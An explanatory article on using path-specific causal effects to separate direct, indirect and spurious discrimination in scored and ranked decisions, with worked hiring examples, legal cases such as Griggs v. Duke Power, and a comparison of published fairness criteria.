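# Path-specific effects and direct versus indirect discrimination in ranked decisions

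## Ranked decisions, causal graphs and two kinds of discrimination

Employers, lenders and universities often choose among people by scoring and ranking them. One group may rank lower than another because the ranker uses group membership itself, a stand-in for it such as a postcode, or a qualification on which the groups differ. Path-specific effects are a tool from causal inference for dividing the difference between groups according to the causal path that produced it. Computer scientists have used them since the 2010s to measure direct and indirect discrimination, both of which British and American law recognise.

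The protected attribute, written C, is a trait on which law or ethics forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or religion. To keep the mathematics simple, most of the literature gives C two values, c+ for the favoured group and c− for the disfavoured group.

### Scores, orders and cut-offs

A ranker computes a score (S) for each candidate and sorts the candidates by it. The decision maker then sets a cut-off, a score or position above which candidates get the interview, the loan or the place. The score may come from a formula written by a person or from a model trained on past decisions. Sometimes outsiders see only the final order and have to reconstruct the scores.

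Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, give an example from university admissions. Eight applicants, four men and four women, have marks from 1 to 5 for school grades, verbal reasoning and mathematics. The four with the highest total marks, three men and one woman, get interviews. An admissions officer who wants women to have the same share of interviews as of applications can swap the man in fourth place, with 10 points, for the woman in fifth, with 8. One applicant can move up a ranking only if another moves down, whereas an ordinary classifier labels each person separately.

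The three-to-one split does not show whether this university discriminated against women, because the same split can come about in different ways. The formula ignores sex, and the men in the top four may have had better marks. But the marks may reflect worse teaching for girls, in which case one might still object to the ranking. A different formula, with a hidden bonus for men, could also have produced the same four names.

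### Ten applicants and two rankers

*On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) gives a small example in which the biased ranker is the one that looks balanced. Ten people apply for a job, five from each of two racial groups. The company records each applicant's zip code (simplified to two areas) and scores their education and interview from 1 to 5.

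The first ranker's score is the average of the education and interview marks. The second ranker takes the same average and adds 2 points to the score of each member of the favoured group.

| Applicant | Group | Zip area | Education | Interview | First ranker | Second ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u6 | c− | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| u8 | c− | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| u7 | c− | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
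| u10 | c− | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| u4 | c+ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| u5 | c+ | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| u9 | c− | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| u2 | c+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| u3 | c+ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| u1 | c+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Suppose the company hires four people. Under the first ranker, all four (u6, u8, u7 and u10) come from the disfavoured group. Under the second, u4, u5 and u6 tie for first place with 5 points and u8 follows with 4.5, so two hires come from each group. The split would also be even if the company hired six or eight people.

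An auditor who checks only for statistical parity would therefore pass the second ranker and fail the first. Statistical parity requires each group's share of every top portion of the ranking to match its share of the whole pool. The second ranker passes because its bonus almost exactly offsets the better marks of the disfavoured group, whose members average 4.0, compared with 2.1 for the favoured group. Applicant u7, with two marks of 4, loses a job to u4, with a 2 and a 4, solely because of race.

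Wu and colleagues call the first ranker fair because it depends on two objective requirements of the job. That is reasonable for a toy example, but it relies on both requirements being legitimate grounds for a decision. An interviewer can mark one group down, and years of education can reflect who had access to decent schools. Whether a requirement is a legitimate ground is a separate question from whether the ranker uses race, and the law also treats the two separately.

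### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines it as treating a person less favourably than one treats or would treat others "because of a protected characteristic". In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire anyone because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) gives the example of a university that rejects a qualified woman just because of her gender. The second ranker's 2-point bonus is also direct discrimination.

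Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, occurs when a rule that applies to everybody puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies it cannot justify it. In Britain, the rule must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An American employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The classic example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971. A North Carolina power company that had openly kept its Black employees in the worst-paid department began to require a high school diploma or a pass in two aptitude tests for work in the better ones. In the state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court traced the difference to segregated and inferior schooling, and noted that white employees without diplomas had continued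 to do those jobs satisfactorily. Although it accepted that the company had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate, the Court held them unlawful as "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" because the company had shown no link between them and job performance.

Both definitions are about causes. Direct discrimination is treatment *because of* the attribute, and an American claimant alleging disparate impact must show that a particular practice *causes* it. (The reach of this second rule is in dispute: in June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, in an opinion that, as the National Law Review pointed out, does not amend Title VII.)

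A balanced final result does not necessarily protect an employer. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had used a written examination as the first hurdle for promotion to supervisor. According to an account published by the Cato Institute, 46% of the Black candidates and 20% of the white candidates failed it. The agency then used other criteria to choose among those who passed, and promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that this favourable "bottom line" was no defence to a claim about the examination. The agency's later choices had offset the group gap, much as the bonus does in the ten-applicant example, but candidates who had failed the examination were still excluded from promotion.

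American law has not settled how far the same reasoning extends to claims of intentional discrimination. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Pupils from richer schools, where Asian American children are concentrated, need higher test results to enter the admissions lottery. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented among those admitted relative to their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targets it must first show that the policy harmed it disproportionately.

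### Causal graphs and interventions

To separate the reasons behind a gap, an analyst first has to write down how the variables influence one another. The usual device is a causal graph: a diagram in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Zhang and colleagues use a small one for a bank that decides on loans. With a credit score in place of the bank's yes or no, it contains these routes from race to the outcome:

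- race → score
- race → zip code → score
- race → income → score

Zip code and income are mediators, meaning that the protected attribute affects them and they affect the score. In this example, income is an allowed mediator (X) because a bank has good reason to care whether an applicant can repay. Zip code is a disallowed mediator (R). American lenders' practice of rejecting people because of their neighbourhood is called redlining. Because the racial make-up of areas differs, zip code can serve as a proxy for race even if no one mentions race. The direct arrow from race to score represents the use of race itself.

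The arrows left out of the graph matter as much as those included. For instance, leaving out an arrow from zip code to income means assuming that moving people to another area would not change their incomes. Someone who doubts this would add the arrow, and may then get a different answer from the same data.

Each variable depends on its direct causes, its "parents" in the graph, plus chance. Once the values of the parents are known, anything else that lies upstream of a variable or off to the side carries no further information about it. This assumption, the local Markov condition, allows the analyst to build the probability of a complete profile from small pieces. One takes the probability of each variable given its parents and multiplies them together. For the loan graph, with small letters for particular values, that gives

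P(c, r, x, s) = P(c) · P(r | c) · P(x | c) · P(s | c, r, x)

where the bar means "given". The last piece, for example, is the probability of a score s for a person of group c with zip code r and income x.

So far this only describes what one would observe. Causal claims concern what would happen if somebody reached in from outside and changed something. An intervention, written do(R = r) or just do(r), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally have determined it. Suppose the bank's computer replaced every applicant's zip code with the same one. The mechanism that links race to zip code would no longer operate, so its piece drops out of the product. The others stay as they were, with the chosen value put in wherever zip code appears:

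P(c, x, s | do(r)) = P(c) · P(x | c) · P(s | c, r, x)

This is the truncated factorisation formula. In general, when we fix any set of variables **X** at values **x**, we multiply only the factors for the remaining variables.

P(**y** | do(**x**)) = ∏ P(y | parents of Y), over every variable Y outside **X**, with **X** = **x**

The loan formula differs from the distribution among people who live at zip code r. The first piece is P(c) in the formula and P(c | r) in that distribution, because we learn something about people's race by observing where they live, but not by setting their zip code.

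The ten job applicants show how large the difference can be. Under the first ranker, the seven people in zip area 1 score 2.6 on average and the three in area 0 score 4.0. This ranker does not use zip codes, so changing every applicant's recorded area would not change any score. The averages differ because all five members of the favoured group, who have the weaker marks, happen to live in area 1. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that area 1 is a handicap.

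### The total effect

The same operation applied to the protected attribute gives the broadest causal measure of a group difference. The total effect is the change in the average score if everyone were moved from c− to c+ and every consequence followed, through zip code, income and anything else downstream. With E for the average,

TE(c+, c−) = E[S | do(c+)] − E[S | do(c−)]

What it could mean to set a person's race or sex from outside is controversial, but the calculation itself is short. In the loan graph no arrow points into race. Removing the piece P(c) from the product leaves

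P(r, x, s | do(c)) = P(r | c) · P(x | c) · P(s | c, r, x)

and this is exactly the distribution one observes among people of group c. The total effect is then nothing more than the observed difference between the group averages:

TE(c+, c−) = E[S | c+] − E[S | c−]

Wu and colleagues write it in a form that is useful for later calculations. Let **q** stand for a profile, meaning a combination of values of everything other than C that feeds directly into the score, and let μ(c, **q**) be the average score of people in group c with that profile. Then

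TE(c+, c−) = Σ [ μ(c+, **q**) · P(**q** | c+) − μ(c−, **q**) · P(**q** | c−) ]

where the sum runs over all profiles. Two things can differ between the groups in this expression: how the ranker scores a given profile, and how common each profile is.

The result depends on the assumption that nothing in the graph causes C. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a protected attribute is an inherent part of a person. It can fail if the data cover only people who chose to apply and that choice depended on both race and education. The gap among applicants may then differ from the effect of race in the wider population.

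If the ten applicants are treated as the whole population, the favoured group has an average score of 2.1 under the first ranker and the disfavoured group 4.0, so the total effect is −1.9. Under the second ranker the averages are 4.1 and 4.0, so the total effect is 0.1. For the hiring decision, the total effect is the difference between the shares of each group above the cut-off. With four places, the first ranker selects none of the favoured group and four-fifths of the disfavoured group, an effect of −0.8. The second selects two-fifths of each group, so the effect is zero.

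The total effect is a causal quantity, but it has the same flaw as the auditor's head count, because it is close to zero for the one ranker that adds points for race. Its value here is 0.1, which is the bonus of 2 minus the 1.9 by which the favoured group trails on marks. A real ranker may reward the same qualification differently in each group, or pick up race partly through an address, and then no one can read the components off the formula. Zhang and colleagues therefore used path-specific effects, in which the change from c− to c+ is transmitted along some arrows of the graph while the others still transmit c−.

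## How an effect along chosen paths is defined

Suppose that an employer scores job applicants who differ in three respects. They belong to group c+ or c− (C = 1 or 0), they live in an affluent postcode area or elsewhere (R = 1 or 0), and they have relevant experience or lack it (X = 1 or 0). Group membership affects postcode and experience, but neither of these affects the other. In c+, 80% of applicants live in an affluent area and 60% have experience. In c−, the shares are 30% and 50%. The average score of applicants with a given profile is

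μ(c, r, x) = 50 + 4c + 6r + 20x + 2cr

With the last term, an affluent postcode earns a c− applicant 6 points and a c+ applicant 8. A model trained on past decisions could learn this pattern if recruiters were more impressed by an affluent postcode when the applicant came from the favoured group.

The average score is 72.4 in c+ and 61.8 in c−. Nothing causes C in this example, so the total effect is the difference, 10.6 points. We want to know how much of this effect passes along the direct arrow, how much through postcode (here a disallowed mediator) and how much through experience (an allowed one).

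### Nested counterfactuals

For an applicant from c−, S(c+) is the score she would have received had she belonged to c+. It reflects every consequence of that change, which might include living somewhere else and having a different career. Courts often ask a narrower question. In 1996 an American appeals court said the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

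Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), turned this test into a formula. "Everything else" means the postcode and experience that the applicant has as a member of c−, written R(c−) and X(c−). The score in question is therefore

S(c+, R(c−), X(c−))

This is a nested counterfactual, the score a person would have with one value of the protected attribute if the mediators took the values they would have had under another. The intervention do(c+) cannot produce this score because it changes C for both the score and the mediators.

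A simpler way to hold everything else constant is to give all applicants the same postcode and experience. Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect. It has two values in the example, because switching C adds 4 points if everyone lives outside the affluent areas and 6 if everyone lives inside them. A nested counterfactual instead leaves each person with the mediators they would naturally have. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving the drug. The drug has a direct effect if we fix the patient's aspirin at a normal dose, but none if we keep it at its untreated level of zero.

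### Natural direct and indirect effects

The natural direct effect is the average change when only the scoring formula responds to the switch from c− to c+:

NDE(c+, c−) = E[S(c+, R(c−), X(c−))] − E[S(c−)]

With c− postcodes, 70% of people gain 4 points and 30% gain 6, so the natural direct effect is 4.6. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank that discriminates by race, where the same quantity is the expected change in approvals for disadvantaged applicants if the bank were told to treat them as members of the advantaged group.

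Indirect effects are harder to define, because no variable sits on the direct arrow for an analyst to hold constant. In a book published a year earlier, Pearl had himself judged that the concept had no operational meaning. His solution was to reverse the nesting. The scoring formula continues to receive c−, while the mediators take the values they would have under c+:

NIE(c+, c−) = E[S(c−, R(c+), X(c+))] − E[S(c−)]

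In the example, the share of people in affluent areas rises by 0.5 and the share with experience rises by 0.1. Being in an affluent area adds 6 points and having experience adds 20, so the natural indirect effect is 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.0.

In Pearl's example, a law forbids employers to ask about applicants' sex. If nothing else reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women would come through qualifications. A policymaker could use the indirect effect to predict that difference before passing the law.

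### Switching individual arrows

The figure of 5.0 combines the effects through postcode and experience, which an auditor may want to judge differently. Pearl's paper also defines effects along any chosen set of paths, and *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) developed the theory. One can picture each arrow leaving C as a wire that carries either c+ or c−. The calculation has four steps.

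1. Choose a set of paths, π. Arrows from C that begin a path in π carry c+, and the other arrows from C carry c−.
2. Let each mediator take the value it would have given what its own arrow carries.
3. Compute the score from those mediators and from whatever the direct arrow carries.
4. Average over the population and subtract the average score when every arrow carries c−.

In symbols, with "c+ along π" as shorthand for the mixed setting,

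PSE_π(c+, c−) = E[S(c+ along π, c− elsewhere)] − E[S(c−)]

Three arrows leave C in the example, so there are eight settings.

| Direct arrow | Arrow to postcode | Arrow to experience | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c− | c− | c− | 61.8 |
| c+ | c− | c− | 66.4 |
| c− | c+ | c− | 64.8 |
| c− | c− | c+ | 63.8 |
| c+ | c+ | c− | 70.4 |
| c+ | c− | c+ | 68.4 |
| c− | c+ | c+ | 66.8 |
| c+ | c+ | c+ | 72.4 |

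Each path-specific effect from the c− baseline is one row's value minus the top row's. The direct effect is 66.4 − 61.8 = 4.6, the postcode effect is 3.0 and the experience effect is 2.0. Switching both mediator arrows gives the natural indirect effect of 5.0, and switching all three arrows gives the total effect of 10.6.

The same scheme works for several protected attributes at once, such as race and sex, each with its own arrows to switch. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *The Fairness Hierarchy*, use it to generate predictions under a series of fairness standards that differ in which paths they allow.

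### Why the parts do not add up

The three separate effects sum to 9.6, which is 1.0 less than the total effect. The missing point comes from the term 2cr, which adds 2 points only when a person is scored as c+ and lives in an affluent area. Moving from c− to c+ raises the share of people in affluent areas by 0.5, but these additional people get the 2 points only if the direct arrow also carries c+. They never get them when we switch one arrow at a time from the c− baseline.

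If we start from c+ instead, the direct effect is larger. Switching the direct arrow back to c− lowers the average from 72.4 to 66.8, a loss of 5.6 points, because 80% of people now have the postcode that earns the extra 2 points. The postcode effect grows from 3.0 to 4.0 for the same reason. From this baseline the parts sum to 11.6, which is 1.0 more than the total effect.

Pearl proved that the total effect always equals one part minus the other part computed for the reverse switch, from c+ to c−.

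TE(c+, c−) = NDE(c+, c−) − NIE(c−, c+) = 4.6 − (−6.0) = 10.6

TE(c+, c−) = NIE(c+, c−) − NDE(c−, c+) = 5.0 − (−5.6) = 10.6

The table shows why. We can get from the top row to the bottom one by switching the direct arrow first, which adds 4.6, and then the two mediator arrows, which adds 6.0. If we switch the mediator arrows first, they add 5.0, and the direct arrow then adds 5.6. In a linear model without interactions, the effect of the reverse switch has the same size and the opposite sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

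Published work on discrimination uses both baselines. In his hiring example, Pearl starts from men and asks how their chances would change if employers treated their applications as women's. Zhang and colleagues start from the disfavoured group. For the same employer, the direct effect would be 5.6 points in size with Pearl's baseline and 4.6 with theirs.

The choice of baseline should depend on the question. A claimant who wants to know how many points people like her lost through the use of group membership needs the c− baseline, because members of c− would have gained 4.6 points on average. An employer considering a change to the formula needs to know how much each option would reduce the gap. Scoring everyone as c− would reduce it by 5.6 points, to 5.0, whereas scoring everyone as c+ would reduce it by only 4.6, to 6.0.

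Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the choice somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, because it only assigns the interaction to one part of the effect or the other. In a discrimination case, one could argue for assigning it to the direct effect, because the employer values the same address differently depending on who lives there. But one could also argue for the indirect effect, because the extra gap would vanish if the two groups lived in the same places.

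Averaging over all the possible orders avoids the choice. Three arrows can be switched in six orders, and in each order the steps sum to the total effect. The direct arrow contributes 4.6 in the three orders where it is switched before the postcode arrow, and 5.6 in the other three.

| Part | From c− | From c+ | Average over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Postcode | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
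| Experience | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 9.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 |

The averages add up to the total effect, but they are harder to interpret. With one mediator, Daniel and colleagues can describe a randomised experiment in which the averaged effects would appear, but they know of no similarly intuitive interpretation for two or more. In the example, 4.6 and 5.6 are each the answer to a definite question, but their average, 5.1, doesn't correspond to how anyone is treated.

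### When one mediator affects another

So far postcode has had no effect on experience. Suppose instead that relevant work is easier to find in affluent areas, so that 64% of people there have experience, compared with 44% elsewhere, whatever their group. The shares with experience are still 60% in c+ and 50% in c−, and the average scores do not change. But the 2.0 points that we attributed to experience now come through the path C → R → X → S, which includes both the disallowed mediator and the allowed one.

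Switching the arrow from C to postcode changes the score by both the 3.0 points that postcode adds by itself and these 2.0. Separating them requires switching arrows further down the graph, which Pearl's general definition permits. Experience is then set by the postcode a person would have under c+, while the scoring formula still uses the postcode under c−. This gives the same person two postcodes at once, and Avin and colleagues proved that even ideal experiments cannot in general measure an effect that requires this.

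The number of possible decompositions also grows quickly with the number of mediators. When there are two mediators and one affects the other, there are four paths: the direct one, one through each mediator alone, and one through both. Daniel and colleagues show that there are 24 ways to divide the total effect among these paths. For n mediators in a causal sequence, the number is (2ⁿ)!, which is 40,320 for three mediators.

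The order of switching may matter less in practice than it sounds. Daniel and colleagues studied the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure among 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk, with body mass index and a liver enzyme as mediators. The total effect was 7.63 mmHg. The eight possible versions of the direct effect ranged only from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg, and the versions of the effect through the enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg. There was little evidence of interactions in these data, and without interactions the order makes no difference.

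A coarser division is often enough. Daniel and colleagues suggest merging the shared path with one of the two mediators. In the altered example, merging it with postcode gives 5.0 for postcode and 0 for experience, while merging it with experience gives 3.0 for postcode and 2.0 for experience. Zhang and colleagues in effect choose 5.0 for postcode, because they count every path that includes a disallowed mediator as indirect discrimination. One cannot determine mathematically whether experience that somebody gained because of their address is still a fair ground for hiring.

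Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply averaging to this problem in *PopResume*, which tests AI systems that score résumés. They divide the mediators into qualifications (education and work experience) and proxies (name and address). They argue that there is no unique order in which to switch the two sets, because each may influence the other. They therefore measure the effect of qualifications before and after switching the proxies, and take the mean. They do the same for the proxies. They hold the direct arrow at c+ throughout, and the two averages sum to the indirect effect measured from that baseline.

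In the original example, postcode does not affect experience. If the employer gave 10 more points to experienced applicants from affluent areas, switching experience would add 2.3 points with postcodes at their c− values and 2.8 with postcodes at their c+ values. Yu and colleagues' measure would be the average of the two, 2.55.

Even with averaging, one must still decide which mediator influences which. In both of Yu and colleagues' orders, the proxies influence qualifications and not the reverse. If postcode determines experience, as in the altered example, their formula assigns the whole indirect effect to the proxy. If people with better careers move to better areas, the arrow runs from experience to postcode, and the formula would have to change.

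### Gaps that the attribute did not cause

All of these quantities describe effects of C, but a gap can also exist because something else influences both C and the score. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a company accused of religious discrimination. It hires only on education, and in this example education makes people less religious. Hiring rates differ between believers and non-believers because of the path religion ← education → hiring, but the total, direct and indirect effects of religion are all zero.

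Zhang and Bareinboim call such a contribution a spurious effect. The route is also called a back-door path because it enters the protected attribute through an incoming arrow. *Fair Enough?* (2023) places spurious effects causally before the attribute and direct and indirect effects after it.

To include this part, Zhang and Bareinboim calculate the effects within one group. Let M stand for all the mediators. Among people who actually belong to c+, the indirect and the reversed direct effects are

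IE(c+, c− | c+) = E[S(c−, M(c+)) | c+] − E[S(c−) | c+]

DE(c−, c+ | c+) = E[S(c−, M(c+)) | c+] − E[S(c+) | c+]

The spurious effect compares the two groups after giving everyone the same value of C:

SE = E[S(c−) | c+] − E[S(c−) | c−]

If the groups still differ when both have c−, the difference cannot be a consequence of C. The observed gap then divides exactly:

E[S | c+] − E[S | c−] = SE + IE(c+, c− | c+) − DE(c−, c+ | c+)

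Suppose the employer also gives 5 points to applicants over 40, who make up half of c+ and a fifth of c−. Age is not a consequence of group membership, and here it affects neither postcode nor experience. The observed gap rises from 10.6 to 12.1 points, which the causal explanation formula divides into 1.5 spurious, 5.0 indirect and 5.6 direct.

A spurious effect can also offset a direct one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small hiring example with a direct effect of one-sixth against women and a spurious effect of one-sixth in their favour.

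Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build their method on a template called the standard fairness model. It sorts variables into four sets:

- the protected attribute
- confounders, which the attribute does not influence but which may be related to it and affect the outcome
- mediators, which the attribute may influence
- the outcome

The analyst does not have to specify how the variables within a set affect one another, so the template is much easier to complete than a full causal graph. However, the template assumes that no unmeasured common cause links the sets.

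For admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, the set of confounders is empty and department choice is the mediator. Men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. Plečko and Bareinboim show that a model with no direct effect can generate this gap. In that model, men apply to science departments 20 points more often, and applying to one raises any applicant's chance of admission by 70 points (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). For COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending, they treat age and sex as confounders and criminal history as a mediator between race and the prediction. Non-white defendants were 9 points more likely to receive a high-risk label.

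How an analyst classifies the variables can change the findings. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder in their definition of the template, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat it as a mediator. Suppose we reclassify postcode as a confounder in the original employer example, because we think group and address share historical causes but neither causes the other. The gap of 10.6 then consists of 3.0 spurious, 2.0 indirect and 5.6 direct. If the two groups are equally large, the total effect falls from 10.6 to 7.1, even though the applicants and their scores are the same.

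Writers disagree about whether a spurious effect can be discriminatory. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that causal definitions of fairness permit back-door paths because these do not represent effects of race. Zhang and Bareinboim class them as a form of indirect discrimination. If back-door paths are permitted, an analyst who calls postcode a confounder also permits its use. To keep redlining in the analysis, the analyst must therefore examine the spurious effect as well, or defend the claim that group membership determines where people live.

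### Effects for a single person

An average effect can be zero even when the attribute changes individual decisions, because gains and losses can cancel out. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* orders three requirements by strength. The strongest is that no individual's decision would change with the attribute. The second is that the average decision would not change among people with the same observed data, and the weakest is that the average decision would not change across the population.

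In 2017 Kusner and others proposed a standard of the second kind under the name counterfactual fairness. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, give the formula, which for scores is

CE = E[S(c+) | c, r, x] − E[S(c−) | c, r, x]

The person's group, postcode and experience appear after the bar because they are evidence about her, including her unrecorded traits. The calculation uses them to infer those traits, then changes C and lets postcode and experience change in response. A decision process meets the standard if the effect is zero for every combination of features.

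This can be very uncertain for one person. In the employer example, a c− applicant who lives outside the affluent areas and has no experience scores 50, if the formula gives scores exactly. As a member of c+ she would receive 4 more points directly, another 8 if she then lived in an affluent area and another 20 if she then had experience. We know how common each mediator is in each group, but not which individuals would change. As members of c+, between five-sevenths and all of the people with her postcode would live in an affluent area, and between a fifth and all of those without experience would have it, so her expected gain could be anything from about 13.7 to 32 points. Data on more applicants would not narrow this range because, as *Fair Enough?* points out, nobody can observe the same individual in two states.

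Under Kusner's standard, the path through experience is also unfair. For each individual, Chiappa's 2019 path-specific version switches only the paths considered unfair. For this applicant, switching the direct and postcode paths while keeping her experience as it is gives a gain of between about 9.7 and 12 points. Switching the direct path alone gives a gain of exactly 4 points.

### Continuous attributes such as age

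Limiting C to two values is a reasonable simplification for some attributes but a poor one for age. An employer with applicants aged 18 to 65 would have 1,128 pairs of ages to compare along every path. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces these comparisons with derivatives, which measure how fast the score changes as age increases slightly.

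Along a path, the chain rule of calculus applies: one multiplies the rates of change of successive arrows. For a path from age A through mediators V₁ to Vₖ to the score,

path-specific derivative = ∂V₁/∂A × ∂V₂/∂V₁ × … × ∂S/∂Vₖ

Suppose that each year of age brings 0.8 years of experience, and each year of experience adds 1.5 points to the score. The path through experience then contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points per year of age. If the formula also directly deducts 0.5 points per year of age, the score rises by 0.7 points per year of age overall.

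Path-specific derivatives at a given point always sum to the total derivative, unlike the contrasts between c− and c+. But interactions still make the derivative along one path depend on the values of other variables, so ordering matters again when one adds up small changes to compare, say, 30 with 60.

Edström and colleagues require the derivative along a disallowed path to be zero for every person at every age. They prove that if it is zero along all paths from age to the prediction, the direct and indirect effects are zero for any two ages, though spurious effects can remain. The method also needs relationships that change smoothly. If an employer rejects everyone over 60, the derivative is zero at every age except the cut-off, where it does not exist. Auditors would therefore still have to compare applicants on either side of the cut-off.

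## Which paths count as discrimination

The usual way to identify discrimination from path-specific effects is to sort the paths into three groups. The effect along the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the score counts as direct discrimination, and effects along paths through a disallowed mediator count as indirect discrimination. Any effect along the remaining paths is an explained difference, for which the employer is not held responsible. In the original postcode example, with c− as the baseline, this gives 4.6 points of direct discrimination, 3.0 points of indirect discrimination through postcode and 2.0 points explained by experience.

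The calculation takes the labels as given. If the auditor also classed experience as an illegitimate ground, indirect discrimination would rise from 3.0 to 5.0 points, even though no applicant's score would change.

### Mediators that nobody has labelled

Zhang and colleagues ask the analyst to list the attributes whose use nobody can objectively justify, which they call redlining attributes, and they allow every other mediator by default. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) show in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that the analyst can also start from the opposite presumption. Under what they call the sceptical view, every path from the protected attribute to the score is a problem unless it contains a "resolving" variable, which the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Under their benevolent view, only paths through a variable we have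 labelled a proxy are a problem.

Suppose the employer also gives points for unpaid internships, which members of c+ can more often afford, and nobody has considered whether this is legitimate. Under the sceptical view, the resulting difference counts as discrimination until somebody defends it, whereas under the benevolent view and Zhang and colleagues' scheme it doesn't count until somebody objects.

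Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, offer no general presumption and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be a fair requirement for construction workers but not for accountants, so the path from sex through test result to hiring can be allowed for one job and disallowed for the other. They add that a construction firm should not let the number of an applicant's children affect its decision, because women have to bear children and their careers should not suffer for it. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which builds on their work, also treats the choice as specific to the domain.

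Even a widely accepted label for a path can be disputed. Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice as a resolving variable in the Berkeley admissions case, and Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, agree that the effect of sex through department choice is not unfair. But the university decides how many places each department has. If it had limited places in the subjects that women preferred, one could object to the path even though the women had chosen freely.

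### Paths through both kinds of mediator

In the altered version of the employer example, 2.0 points pass along the path group → postcode → experience → score. Zhang and colleagues count these points as indirect discrimination because the path contains a disallowed mediator. The path is also discriminatory under the benevolent view, for the same reason, but not under the sceptical view, because it contains experience.

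Nabi and Shpitser treat paths of this kind as discriminatory in their analysis of Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people that records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They imagine a bank that uses income predictions to find reliable borrowers. They disallow the direct effect of sex and every path from sex through marital status, including those that continue through education or occupation. They allow paths from sex to education that bypass marital status. They estimate that a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if sex were set to male along the disallowed paths.

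| Approach | Mediator without a label | Group → postcode → experience → score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Allowed | Discrimination |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, sceptical view | Suspect | Allowed |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, benevolent view | Allowed | Discrimination |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Depends on the domain | Depends on the domain |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Depends on the domain | Discrimination, if the effect of group on postcode is unfair |

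The rules based on labelled variables ignore the order of the mediators. In the path above, the employer looks at experience, which bears on the job, and the unfairness arose earlier, in who could live where. If people with better careers move to better areas, the path becomes group → experience → postcode → score, and the employer looks at an address, which does not bear on the job. Zhang and colleagues' rule disallows both paths, while the sceptical rule allows both.

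American courts focus on the criterion the employer applied. If the work in *Griggs* had really required a diploma, the history of segregated schooling would probably not have made the requirement unlawful.

Another disagreement is over how to treat a legitimate qualification that an illegitimate mediator has influenced. Suppose each point on an index of neighbourhood affluence adds a year of experience, and membership of c+ raises a person's index by 2 points. The employer looks only at experience. One applicant from c− has an index value of 5 and 8 years of experience, and another from c− has an index value of 3 and 6 years of experience.

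- Kilbertus and colleagues object to any influence of the proxy. In the linear case, they would score people on X − βR, where β is the effect of the proxy on the qualification. Both applicants then have 3 years and tie. The employer needs the address to make this correction, since deleting it from the file would leave its influence on experience in place.
- Chiappa and Gillam object only to the part of the proxy's influence that group membership caused. They would give both applicants the 2 extra index points they would have had as members of c+, and therefore 2 extra years. The applicants now have 10 and 8 years and remain 2 years apart.
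- Nabi and Shpitser average over the variables that lie on disallowed paths, so an individual's own experience drops out. Two applicants from the same group with the same background traits receive the same prediction.

Chiappa and Gillam criticise the averaging because it discards fair information along with unfair information. Nabi and Shpitser had defended this loss as unavoidable, because the recorded values come from an unfair world. In the income example, the accuracy of their predictions fell from 82% to 72%. Losing information is particularly harmful in a ranking, because the employer has no basis for choosing among people with identical predictions.

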